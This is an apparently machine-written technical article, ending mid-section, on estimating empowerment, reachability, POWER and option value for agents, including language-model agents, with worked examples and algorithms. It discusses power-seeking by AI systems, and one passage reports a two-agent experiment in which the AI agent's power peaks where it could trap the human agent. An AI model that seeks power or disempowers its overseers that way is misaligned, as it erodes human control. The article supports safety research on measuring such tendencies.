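# Estimating empowerment and option value in large and language-based environments

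## What empowerment, average optimal value and reachability measure

In artificial intelligence research, an agent's power is its ability to bring about whatever outcomes it might want. An agent is anything that observes and acts, such as an animal, a robot, a board game player or a program that clicks through web pages. Three measures of power recur in the literature. Reachability counts the states of the world that the agent can get to. Empowerment measures how much information the agent's actions carry into the future. Average optimal value measures how well an ideally competent agent would do from its present situation, averaged over many goals it might have. The best-known version of average optimal value is called POWER.

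Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005, in *Empowerment*, while looking for a utility function that would suit any organism or robot without a designer having to tune it to a task. They noticed that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as social rank does for a chimpanzee and money in a bank account does for a person. POWER came later, from a debate about whether highly intelligent machines would seek power whatever their goals. Some researchers expected that they would, and others thought this projected human instincts onto software. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) wanted a definition of power precise enough to prove theorems about.

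Safety researchers now have two uses for such a number. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that recognising when an AI system is amassing power requires some way to measure power. A measure is also needed to recognise when people are losing control, which may happen through many small, unremarkable transfers.

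### States, actions and goals

All three quantities are defined on the same model of a situation, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has states, actions, and a table of transition probabilities that gives the chance of each possible next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, either an action or a probability for each action.

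A reward function R represents a goal by giving every state a number. Later rewards usually count for less, so a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 (with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much). The value of a policy from a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards, and the optimal value is the highest that any policy achieves. Q_R(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally for R afterwards.

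Reachability and empowerment depend only on what can happen in an environment, so they don't require a reward function specifying what should happen. POWER also requires a probability distribution over reward functions.

Three small situations serve as a running example. In each, the agent acts once and then lands in an outcome that it never leaves, collecting that outcome's reward at every step from then on. The outcomes' rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

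- In state A there are two actions, and each leads with certainty to its own outcome. A web page with two working links would be like this.
- In state B there are four outcomes, all equally likely, and the agent's action makes no difference, as with a page whose every button opens a random article.
- In state C there are four actions and four outcomes. Each action gives the intended outcome with probability 0.7 and each of the other three with probability 0.1. Here the links are real but the server is faulty.

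Most people would put B last. Whether A or C gives more power is less obvious, and the formal measures disagree about it.

### Counting what the agent can reach

The reachable-state count of a state s is the number of other states the agent has some chance of reaching from s. Some variants count only states within n steps, and others give a state at distance d the weight γ^d so that distant states count for less. Game players have long used this idea. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv recall that Othello players improved their strategy when they discovered "mobility", the number of moves open to a player, and learned to seek more of it.

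A has 2 reachable outcomes, and B and C have 4 each. B and C tie because the count includes every outcome that has any chance of occurring, even if the agent has no influence over it. One can fix this by counting only outcomes that some action leads to with at least a set probability, but the ranking then depends on the threshold chosen. With a threshold of 0.5, B drops to 0 and C keeps its 4. At 0.75, C also drops to 0 and A ranks first.

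### Entropy, mutual information and empowerment

Empowerment deals with chance through information theory, the mathematics that Claude Shannon developed for communication over noisy lines. The entropy of a random quantity X measures how uncertain one is about it before looking:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2, and a certainty has 0. Conditional entropy, H(X | Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains on average once one knows Y. The difference between the two is the mutual information, the amount that one quantity tells about the other:

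I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Now let A be the agent's action and S′ the state that follows. I(A; S′) is the amount that someone who sees only the result could learn about what the agent did. This depends on how the agent picks its actions, because an agent that always does the same thing leaves nothing to learn. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv therefore took the largest value that any way of choosing could produce. For a fixed starting state s,

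empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

where p(a) is the probability of each action. Engineers know this maximum as the channel capacity: the agent is the sender, the world is the line, and the future state is the message as received. The maximum makes empowerment a fact about the situation and the body that the agent has in it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field's first years, stress that the distribution that reaches the maximum is only a device for calculating, and that even an agent in search of high empowerment does not act by it. Such an agent works out how it could affect the world and then moves towards places where it could affect it more.

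In state A, choosing each action half the time gives the outcome 1 bit of entropy. Knowing the action determines the outcome, so the empowerment is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. In state B, the outcome has 2 bits of entropy whether or not the action is known, so the empowerment is 2 − 2 = 0 bits. In state C, the four actions are symmetric, so the best choice is to use them equally, which gives the outcome 2 bits of entropy. Once the action is known, the possible outcomes have probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The remaining entropy is 1.36 bits, so the empowerment is about 2 − 1.36 = 0.64 bits.

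*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a second paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, illustrates state B with an agent that has a hundred different actions but no control, because they all have the same perceived result. When every action has exactly one result, no uncertainty remains once the action is known, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct results, which is the reachable-state count.

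Agents usually need several steps to get what they want, so the definition extends to sequences of actions. In n-step empowerment, the sender's message is a sequence of n actions and the received message is the state that follows. The agent usually fixes the sequence in advance. If it can instead react to what happens along the way, the result is "closed-loop" empowerment, which is harder to compute and never smaller. On an unbounded grid, an agent that can step in four directions or stay put can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 bits for one step, log₂ 13 for two, and log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, for five.

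Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the grid. If the agent cannot move the box, five-step empowerment near it falls slightly, to as low as 5.86 bits, because the box blocks some paths. If the agent can push the box and see where it is, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits beside it, because the agent now controls the box's position as well as its own. If the agent can push the box but its sensor does not detect it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere again.

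Empowerment therefore depends on how the future is described. The original definition used the agent's sensor readings, on the grounds that control is no use to an agent that cannot perceive it. Later writers often use the state of the environment instead, which also counts effects the agent cannot perceive.

Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows about its current state. Suppose that in one room a lever opens the door when up and closes it when down, and in another room it does the reverse. An agent that knows which room it is in has 1 bit of empowerment, while one that cannot tell the rooms apart and thinks them equally likely has none.

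### Average optimal value and POWER

Turner and colleagues start from one of many philosophical accounts of power, which defines it as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP, the optimal value of a state for a reward function R measures how well an agent could pursue the goal R from that state. Averaging this value over a distribution of reward functions gives the average optimal value, which measures how well the agent could pursue goals in general.

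As a measure of power this raw average has two faults. It includes the reward of the state where the agent already stands, over which it has no control. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1: in state A it is 6.5 at γ = 0.9 and 66.5 at γ = 0.99, though the agent's choices are the same. POWER removes both faults by subtracting the current reward and rescaling:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_R[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

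Here E_R is the average over reward functions R, and V*_R(s) is the optimal value of state s under R. The result is on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

In state A the agent looks at the two rewards and takes the larger. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so POWER is 0.667. In state B the agent gets a random outcome, worth 0.5 on average. In state C it aims for the best of four outcomes, which averages 0.8, and reaches it 70% of the time. Otherwise it gets one of the other three, which average 0.4, so POWER is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68. The discount factor doesn't affect any of these figures because the outcomes are permanent.

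POWER depends on the discount rate γ when an agent can visit a good state but cannot stay there. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent can either remain in its current state or step to a neighbour that always sends it straight back. If the neighbour has the higher reward, the agent can collect that reward only every other step. POWER in the current state is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls towards 0.583 as γ approaches 1. It would be 2/3 if the agent could choose between the two states and stay in either.

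Edouard Harris, co-founder of Gladstone AI, computed POWER across gridworld mazes and found that the discount factor also affects which cells have high POWER. For a short-sighted agent, POWER was high at every junction, intermediate in corridors and low at dead ends. For a far-sighted agent, it was concentrated in a few cells near the centre of the maze, close to everything else. The discount factor affects POWER roughly as the number of steps affects empowerment.

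POWER also depends heavily on the distribution of goals it averages over. Turner and colleagues note that if the distribution puts all its weight on the goal "be in the shut-down state", the shut-down state has the highest POWER. Their theorems avoid this problem by comparing states across most distributions, but anyone computing POWER has to choose one.

### Option value

State B has a POWER of 0.5 although the agent there controls nothing. The figure is just the average reward. To isolate what the agent gains by choosing, one compares a choice made with the goal in view with a choice made before the goal is known:

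option value(s) = E_R[max over a of Q_R(s, a)] − max over a of E_R[Q_R(s, a)]

The first term is the average value when the agent can pick the best action for each goal. In the second term, the agent must commit to one action for all goals. Decision theorists call a difference of this form the value of perfect information.

Every action in the example is worth 0.5 on the POWER scale to an agent that does not yet know its goal. Option value is therefore 0.667 − 0.5 = 0.167 in A, 0 in B and 0.18 in C.

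POWER is based on the same idea. Harris explains POWER by asking how you should position yourself today if you know that you will have a goal but don't yet know which one. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes a game in which a human tells an AI system its objective only after the system has begun to act, so the system's best strategy is to perform well on average across the plausible objectives.

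Option value, as the formula defines it, concerns only the present choice. Consider a corridor state with a single action, which leads into state A. The option value at the corridor is zero, because the agent has nothing to choose there and loses nothing by learning its goal one step later. POWER at the corridor is close to 2/3 for a patient agent, because the choice in A still lies ahead. Option value is therefore the right measure for finding out whether the agent faces a choice that matters now, while POWER measures how good the state is to be in.

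### Why A and C change places

| State | Reachable outcomes | Empowerment (bits) | POWER | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two certain outcomes | 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| B: four outcomes at random | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C: four outcomes, 70% reliable | 4 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| C if its actions never failed | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

C scores higher than A on the count and on POWER, but A scores much higher than C on empowerment. The last row shows that this disagreement comes from the noise in the actions. When n outcomes can each be reached with certainty, the count is n, empowerment is log₂ n and POWER is n/(n + 1). All three increase with n, so they always rank one-step situations without chance in the same order. The sizes of the gaps still differ: going from 100 outcomes to 200 adds one bit of empowerment but only 0.005 of POWER.

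Noise lowers empowerment and option value at different rates. When the reliability of C's actions falls from 1 to 0.7, empowerment falls by 68%, because an outcome that only probably reflects the action gives much less information about it. Option value falls by only 40%, because a miss still leads to another outcome, and a random outcome is tolerable under uniform rewards. If p is the chance of the intended outcome and the misses are spread evenly, C's POWER is 0.4 + 0.4p, which exceeds A's when p is above 2/3. C's empowerment exceeds A's only when p is above about 0.81. Between those two thresholds, including at 0.7, the measures rank A and C in opposite orders.

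Which answer is right depends on how much a miss matters, which depends on the reward distribution. Suppose each outcome is worth 1 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. Then C has a POWER of 0.25 and A has 0.19, because a wider choice is more likely to include a good outcome. Reliability matters more when the aim is to avoid bad outcomes. If each outcome is instead worth 1 with probability 0.9, A has a POWER of 0.99 and C has 0.96, because even a careful agent in C sometimes ends up in a bad one.

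The same tension appears in the attainment measure that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues adopt from Heitzig and Potham. It raises the chance of attaining each goal to a power ζ, adds up the results and takes the logarithm. If the goals are the outcomes themselves, the sum is 2 for A and 4 × 0.7^ζ for C, so C scores higher when ζ is below about 1.94 and A scores higher when it is above. Heitzig and Potham require ζ to exceed 1 so that the measure favors reliable attainment over uncertain attainment, but values above 1 can still rank A and C either way.

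Such reversals also occur outside hand-picked cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 one-step states, eight actions and five outcomes. They scored every state for empowerment and for a quantity that rises with goal attainment. The two orderings had a mean rank correlation of 0.58 (Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical orderings), so they were only loosely related in a setting where every outcome was also a possible goal.

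Where this condition fails, the gap can be arbitrarily large. In another of their constructions, a human has four goals and three steps, and a robot decides what the human's actions do. Under one robot policy, the human can flip seven switches that don't affect any goal but can't reach any of the goals, and empowerment is 9 bits. Under the other, the switches are frozen and the human can reach any of the four goals with certainty, but empowerment is only 3.70 bits. Averaging over goals avoids this problem only if the goals don't depend on the switches. POWER would also count the switches if each of their configurations had an independent random reward.

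Turner and colleagues make a different criticism, that n-step empowerment depends only on where the agent ends up after n steps. In one of their examples, empowerment differs between odd and even n, so it never converges as n grows. In another, two states have equal empowerment for every n, even though only one of them lets the agent choose its intermediate and final states independently. POWER distinguishes these two states because it adds up rewards along the way. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that measuring information about whole trajectories could fix empowerment, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define it that way.

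### Agents that act through text

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model reads a description of its situation, such as a web page or a software tool's output, and writes the next action. Developers mostly evaluate such agents by setting tasks and counting successes. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) argue in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* that good tasks take a lot of work to write, and that a test built around a few goals will miss an agent that pursues other goals or has abilities nobody thought to test. They hypothesize that a measure of influence, which needs no list of goals, will track average performance across many goals.

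The maximum in the definition of empowerment is a drawback for this purpose because it describes what the situation would permit, so two agents with the same actions on the same web page get the same score even if one is more skilled. Song and colleagues therefore measure effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between actions and future states under the policy the agent actually follows, averaged over the states it visits. In state A, an agent that takes the first link nine times in ten has an effective empowerment of 0.47 bits, against a maximum of 1. An agent that always takes the first link has an effective empowerment of zero, even if that link is the best one for its goal. Effective empowerment can therefore reflect competence only when behaviour varies, and Song and colleagues give their agents many different goals while collecting the data, though the estimator never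 receives those goals.

POWER has a similar problem because it assumes the agent follows the optimal policy for each goal. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that the reader has the power to win the lottery. They propose a version of POWER that uses the policy the agent would actually come up with for each goal.

Both changes bring the measures closer to what an evaluator wants to know about a particular agent. But they still require the states and transition probabilities of an MDP, and no one has a list of either for a live website.

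## Exact computation in small environments and why it stops scaling

Given every state and transition probability of an environment, a computer can calculate empowerment, optimal value and reachability to any desired precision. Each quantity has its own standard algorithm, and each algorithm becomes impractical for a different reason as the environment grows.

### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Most channels have no formula for the maximum in the definition of empowerment. Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto independently published an iterative solution in 1972. It starts from any distribution over actions, scores how distinctive each action's results are, shifts probability towards the more distinctive actions, and repeats. The score of an action a is

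d(a) = Σ p(s′ | a) log₂ [p(s′ | a) / p(s′)]

where the sum runs over the outcomes s′, and p(s′) is the overall chance of s′ under the current mix of actions. The update multiplies each action's probability by 2^d(a) and then divides by the total so that the probabilities again add up to 1. The average of the scores, weighted by the action probabilities, is the mutual information.

Suppose action 1 always leads to outcome x, action 2 always leads to y, and action 3 leads to x or y with equal chance. If the agent starts by choosing each action with probability 1/3, x and y each have an overall probability of 1/2. Actions 1 and 2 then score 1 bit each and action 3 scores 0, so the information, which is their average, is 2/3 of a bit. The update doubles the first two probabilities and leaves the third alone, giving 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Dividing by their total of 5/3 gives the new probabilities 2/5,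 2/5 and 1/5.

| Updates | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 0.889 |
| 3 | 8/17 | 8/17 | 1/17 | 0.941 |

The outcomes x and y stay equally likely throughout, so the scores never change and the information is 1 minus the probability of action 3. The information approaches the capacity of 1 bit, which an agent would reach by never taking action 3.

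Programs usually stop when the information changes by less than some tolerance. A firmer check uses the fact that the capacity is at least the current information and at most the highest score. After three updates, the capacity here must lie between 0.941 and 1. In state C of the running example, which has four 70%-reliable actions, every action scores 0.64 bits from a uniform start, so the two limits are equal and the algorithm can stop immediately. The starting distribution must give every action some probability, because each update multiplies the existing probabilities and an action that starts at zero stays there.

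Assuming uniform actions avoids the iteration but can greatly underestimate empowerment. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives an example in which 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another. Uniform choice gives about 0.08 bits, while the empowerment is 1 bit. Longer horizons make the underestimate worse. In another example from the paper, an agent has two distinguishable futures at every horizon from one to five steps, but under uniform choice the effective number falls from 2 to 1.14 as the horizon grows, because many of the 32 five-step action sequences end in the same trap.

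To compute n-step empowerment, one first takes each sequence of n actions, multiplies the one-step probabilities along each path it can produce, and adds the products for paths that end in the same state. Jung and colleagues did this for three-step empowerment in a standard test problem, in which a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid picks up a passenger at one of four places and delivers them to another. The problem has 500 states, and the taxi's six actions give 216 three-step sequences. Empowerment was generally high in the middle of the grid and low in the corners. It also rose around a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was aboard, around the destination, because the taxi could do something there that it could do nowhere else. Both locations matter to the taxi's task, although the calculation used no reward.

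### Value iteration and breadth-first search

Value iteration computes the optimal value of every state for one reward function R. It starts with a value of zero everywhere and repeatedly applies the update

V_new(s) = R(s) + γ · max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) V_old(s′)

Each sweep through the states takes in rewards one step further away. In state A, let the two outcomes' rewards be 0.3 and 0.9, and let γ be 0.9. The estimated value of the better outcome rises from 0.9 to 1.71 to 2.44, and converges to 9. The error shrinks by a factor of γ per sweep, so it takes 44 sweeps to come within 1%, or 459 if γ is 0.99. The value of A converges to R(A) + 0.9 × 9. Subtracting R(A) and rescaling as in the definition of POWER gives 0.9, the larger reward. This is one goal's contribution to the average, which needs a separate run for each reward function drawn.

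Breadth-first search counts the states reachable from the current state. It starts with a list that holds only the current state, then goes down the list in order, tries every action in each state, and adds any possible result not already listed. When it reaches the end, the list holds every reachable state. Each added state's distance, the fewest actions that can lead to it, is one more than the distance of the state from which the search first reached it.

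In a deterministic environment, this count is also enough to calculate empowerment, and the search can take far less computation than listing every action sequence. On the open grid described earlier, the 3,125 five-step sequences lead to only 61 cells. Breadth-first search finds these cells by trying five actions in each of the 41 cells reachable within four steps, for a total of 205 moves. For fifteen steps, it tries 2,105 moves, compared with about 30 billion sequences. The search saves work because many routes lead to the same cell, and the possibilities from there are the same whichever route was taken.

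This shortcut doesn't work for empowerment when the environment is noisy, because Blahut–Arimoto requires the full outcome distribution of each action sequence. Two sequences that usually end in the same cell may still differ in how often they end up elsewhere.

### What the exact methods cost

With |A| actions per step, there are |A|^n sequences of n steps. If every web page has 50 clickable elements, there are 50⁵, or about 312 million, sequences of five clicks. Trying each sequence once, at two seconds a click, would take 99 years and give little information about outcome probabilities. A text box on the page would also accept about 140 trillion different strings of ten lower-case letters.

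The missing transition probabilities are a separate difficulty. One could estimate them by learning a model of the environment, but Mohamed and Rezende (2015) preferred to avoid this in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* because they considered accurate models hard to learn.

The number of states also grows quickly. The taxi problem has 500 states, the product of 25 taxi positions, five places for the passenger and four destinations. A second passenger would raise the total to 10,000, and a third to 200,000. This growth affects value iteration most, because although it doesn't list action sequences, it must sweep through all the states that matter to the future. Blahut–Arimoto needs only the states within n steps of the current one, but if each state is a camera image, even that set may be too large to list.

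### Trying fewer action sequences

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to sample action sequences at random and count the distinct outcomes. Without noise, this can only undercount, but it undercounts some places far more than others. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in earlier work on a Minecraft-like world, where an agent with twelve actions looked fifteen steps ahead. If an area with many possible outcomes lies across a bridge, only a few specific opening sequences lead over it, and random sampling mostly misses them. The paper instead uses a search method from game playing that samples more often from opening moves that have so far produced many distinct outcomes per try. It reports better results than random sampling with fewer samples.

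*Impoverished Empowerment*, by Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, selects which action sequences to extend. The agent moves in four directions on a grid. The program first examines all 1,024 five-step sequences and finds the distribution over them that achieves the channel capacity. It then sorts the sequences into 16 groups with similar outcomes and keeps the most typical member of each. From the end of each of these 16, it tries all 1,024 five-step continuations, selects 16 of the resulting ten-step sequences, and repeats the process once to reach fifteen steps. In total it examines 33,792 sequences instead of 4¹⁵, which is over a billion.

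The selected paths look sensible, extending in the four main directions and into several of the corners between them. When the program can keep only a few paths, it tends to drop those ending in places that many routes reach and keep those ending in places that only one route reaches. In a maze of rooms, the choice among equally distinct endpoints was fairly arbitrary until the experimenters replaced 5% of actions with random ones. The program then chose endpoints that were far apart, because an agent aiming for one could otherwise land on another by accident.

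But the number of bits is now a poor measure of empowerment, because sixteen sequences can carry at most 4 bits. On an open grid, the agent can end in 256 different cells after exactly fifteen steps, so its real empowerment is 8 bits, and a state with half as many options could score the same 4 bits. The selection can also miss places that are reachable only through an endpoint it discarded earlier. Anthony and colleagues say they had given up empowerment as a measure of how desirable a state is, in favour of finding useful patterns of action.

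### Sampling from Gaussian models

For continuous states, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, the sum in Blahut–Arimoto becomes an integral that usually has no exact solution. Jung and colleagues replace it with an average over random samples (a Monte Carlo estimate). They assume that each action sequence leads to a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution of end states. The program draws perhaps 200 end states from each distribution and calculates how likely each one would have been under every other sequence. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged.

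They also estimate the unknown transition probabilities by fitting the one-step dynamics to observed transitions with Gaussian processes, a kind of regression that returns a mean and a variance for each prediction. To look several steps ahead, they feed each predicted mean into the next prediction. This ignores the uncertainty built up so far, so the future looks more predictable than it is, but they judged the error harmless over three to five steps.

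With known dynamics and 125 action sequences of only three steps each, a controller that always moved towards the most empowered next state swung a pendulum up and balanced it, even though the motor was too weak to lift it in one go. Its behaviour nearly matched that of a controller optimised for this goal with value iteration. The same method kept a simulated bicycle upright from a wide range of starting angles. One puzzling failure in the bicycle runs disappeared with more samples, which shows how much sampling error can matter near a tipping point.

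The method still enumerates every action sequence and compares each with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of sequences. The 312 million click sequences above would need about 10¹⁷ comparisons per sample. To reach a longer horizon, Jung and colleagues held each action constant for several time steps in the harder tasks. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) did the same a decade later when it applied their method to balancing a pole on a cart, using three actions of ten time steps each.

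A less obvious drawback is that researchers have to choose how much noise to use. In a simulation without noise, almost every continuous action has a distinct result, and empowerment reaches its maximum in every state. Jung and colleagues therefore added artificial noise, setting the amount by trial and error for each task. Too little noise makes all states look equally empowered, and too much makes the effects of different actions hard to distinguish. The resulting values can be compared between states of one task, but their absolute size depends partly on the amount of noise chosen.

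### The linear-Gaussian channel

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2012), in *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain*, avoid enumeration entirely by adding a further assumption, that near the current state the outcome is a linear function of the actions plus Gaussian noise:

S = T·A + Z

Here A is the list of action values, S is the resulting state, Z is the noise, and the matrix T describes how strongly each action moves each part of the state. A standard matrix operation, the singular value decomposition, splits this into independent channels with gains σ₁, σ₂ and so on. If the noise has a variance of 1 in every direction, then

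empowerment = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + σᵢ²Pᵢ), with all Pᵢ adding up to at most P

where Pᵢ is the strength of action, or "power" in the engineer's sense, that goes into channel i. Without the limit P the agent could use enormous actions to drown out the noise, and the capacity would be infinite. (The survey by Salge and colleagues prints this formula with σᵢ unsquared, but received power grows with the square of the gain.)

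Water-filling gives the best division of P. Each channel is treated as a vessel with its floor at height 1/σᵢ², and the vessels are connected so that the water stands at one level. A channel's share of P is the depth of water above its floor. With squared gains of 4 and 1, the floors are at 0.25 and 1. If P is 0.5, the water stays below the second floor and the stronger channel gets everything. If P is 3, the level rises to 2.125, and the channels get 1.875 and 1.125. Most of the computation is a single matrix decomposition per state, regardless of the number of possible action sequences.

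Changing the limit P can change which of two states has higher empowerment. Suppose one state has a single channel with a squared gain of 4, and another has two channels, each with a squared gain of 2. Their empowerments are ½ log₂(1 + 4P) and log₂(1 + P), so the first state's is higher when P is below 2 and the second's is higher when P is above 2. Salge and colleagues saw such reversals with the pendulum. At some settings with more power, a new peak of empowerment appeared around the position where the pendulum hangs straight down, and the controller left it there. They also point out that exact empowerment is particularly good at detecting abrupt gains in freedom, such as when the agent comes within reach of a box it can push, and that a linear model softens these gains.

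*Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) learns the matrix from experience. One neural network compresses observations into a short list of numbers, another compresses action sequences, and a third maps the compressed current state to a matrix that should turn compressed actions into the compressed future state. Training penalises errors in this prediction and in reconstructing the original observations and actions. Decomposing the matrix and applying water-filling then gives an empowerment value, which is the reward for training a controller.

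This method and two others based on learned lower bounds all learned to keep a ball near the centre of a box, but only this method consistently balanced a pendulum upright. It also balanced the pendulum using 64 × 64-pixel images as input, and kept a simulated one-legged hopper standing with a 64-step horizon, far longer than enumeration allows.

These results are good evidence that the estimates work for control, but weaker evidence that they measure empowerment accurately. A controller only needs a correct ranking of nearby states, so an estimate can balance a pendulum while being far off in bits. Zhao and colleagues compare their pendulum estimates with a "ground truth" that is itself a three-step linear-Gaussian calculation, so agreement can't show how much error the linear assumption introduces. Their capacity formula also leaves σ unsquared and assumes a fixed noise level in the compressed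 space, although training doesn't tie the scale of that space to the real noise of the environment.

The approach works for pendulums because a slightly harder push moves them slightly further. Clicks don't have this regularity, because one button may save a document while the button next to it deletes the document.

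## Sampling random reward functions to estimate average optimal value

Average optimal value doesn't depend on similar actions having similar effects. To estimate it, one draws goals at random, works out how well an agent could do at each, and takes the mean. With reward functions R₁ to Rₙ drawn from the chosen distribution, the estimate for a state s is

estimated POWER(s) = (1/n) Σ ((1 − γ)/γ) · (V*_Rᵢ(s) − Rᵢ(s))

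The estimate can be wrong if the sample contains too few goals or if the method that solves for each goal misses the best plan.

### How many goals to draw

The sampled goals' contributions vary around the true POWER with standard deviation σ. The estimate is the mean of n contributions, so its typical distance from the true value, the standard error, is σ/√n. Halving it takes four times as many draws. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does each contribution, and σ cannot exceed 0.5. With 2,500 draws, the standard error is then at most 0.01, regardless of how many states the environment has.

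That may still be too coarse to rank two states. In the running example, σ is 0.236 in state A (two certain outcomes) and 0.145 in state C (four outcomes, 70% reliable), while their POWERs differ by only 0.013. With 100 independent draws for each state, the standard error of the difference is 0.028, and the estimate wrongly puts A ahead nearly a third of the time. Bringing the standard error down to half the difference takes

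n = (0.236² + 0.145²) / 0.0067² ≈ 1,700

draws for each state.

Scoring both states with the same reward functions can reduce the number of draws needed. If A's two outcomes are among C's four, a reward function that gives A a high value usually gives C a high value too, so some of the sampling noise cancels when one value is subtracted from the other, and about 750 draws are enough. With value iteration, sharing reward functions takes no extra computation, because each run returns the value of every state.

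Estimating a small difference in POWER doesn't always require a large sample. For example, a state that can reach any of 200 outcomes with certainty has only 0.005 more POWER than a state that can reach 100. The best of 100 random rewards is nearly always close to 1, so the optimal value hardly varies between draws, and about 20 draws reduce the standard error to half the difference.

Sampling also biases option value downwards. The second term, which is subtracted, is the average value of the best single action for all goals. A finite sample tends to overestimate this term because the drawn goals happen to suit some action. With 100 draws, the estimate of option value for state A averages about 0.150 instead of 0.167. With one draw, it is always zero because the best action for the only goal is also the best action on average.

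### When the solver misses the best plan

In a large environment, researchers can't compute V* exactly. Instead, they train an agent on each sampled reward function, or run a planner for a limited time, and use the value of the resulting policy. That value can't exceed the optimum, so the average is too low, and sampling more reward functions doesn't remove this bias.

The shortfall is largest where good plans are hard to find. Suppose one web page has ten outcomes, each a click away. Another has two outcomes a click away and 98 more behind a login form that the solver never learns to fill in. For a patient agent, POWER is 0.909 on the first page and 0.990 on the second. The solver's values average 0.909 and 0.667, so the second page is wrongly ranked below the first, and this error can't be detected from the standard errors.

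Taking the value from a learned function, instead of running the policy and adding up its rewards, can also make estimates too high. Q-learning, a standard method that learns Q_R(s, a) by trial and error, bases each update on the highest of several uncertain estimates, which is often too high.

The shortfall may be informative for someone evaluating a particular agent, because an agent that can't get past the login form can't use the 98 outcomes behind it. But the average then measures both the agent's skill and the state's possibilities, and theorems about optimal agents don't automatically apply to it (bounds for imperfect optimisers come later).

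### POWER maps for one agent and for two

Harris's maze maps avoid most of the solver's error because the mazes are small enough for value iteration. Gladstone AI released the code as POWERplay, an open-source Python toolchain. On a 3 × 3 grid, POWER is highest in the centre, which is at most two steps from any other cell, and lowest in the corners, which are up to four steps away. On a 220-cell grid, the discount factor has the same effect as in the maze.

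Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, extended the calculation to two agents that represent a human and a powerful AI system. The experiments train the agents in turn because, if both had to respond optimally to each other, the result could depend on which of several equilibria they reached. For each pair of reward functions, the human agent first learns its best policy without a trained opponent. The program then freezes that policy and trains the AI agent against it. Each agent's POWER is its average value when the two act together.

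Because the human agent never adapts to the AI agent, its estimated value is no longer an average *optimal* value. A drop in this estimate may mean that the human agent has fewer options or that its policy is out of date.

The test environment was a maze of 31 cells, so two agents that can share a cell have 961 joint positions. The experimenters drew the two agents' rewards independently, so neither had a reason to help or harm the other, and then measured the correlation between the agents' POWERs across all positions.

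| | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, which means that positions good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. Blocking weakened the negative correlation for short-sighted agents, because both lost POWER when they stood next to each other, but strengthened it for far-sighted agents. The AI agent's POWER was highest at the positions from which it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor of the maze. Harris and simonsdsuo noticed that the value of this option appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above 0.9.

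The conflict in the left-hand column comes from the choice of reward distribution, unlike the corridor trap, which comes from the maze. The agents in that column can share a cell, so neither can obstruct the other. But each reward function gives an independent number to every *joint* position, so the human agent may want the AI agent to be in a particular cell. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, the correlations in that column would be exactly zero.

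### Penalising changes in what the agent could achieve

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses random goals to limit the damage an agent does when its own goal is badly specified. A factory robot with such a goal may break expensive equipment, and correcting the goal afterwards won't repair the equipment. The paper's method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary reward functions. The hope is that an agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals will also stay able to pursue the one its designers should have specified.

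For auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, the penalty for taking action a in state s is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_Rᵢ(s, a) − Q_Rᵢ(s, ∅)|

where ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

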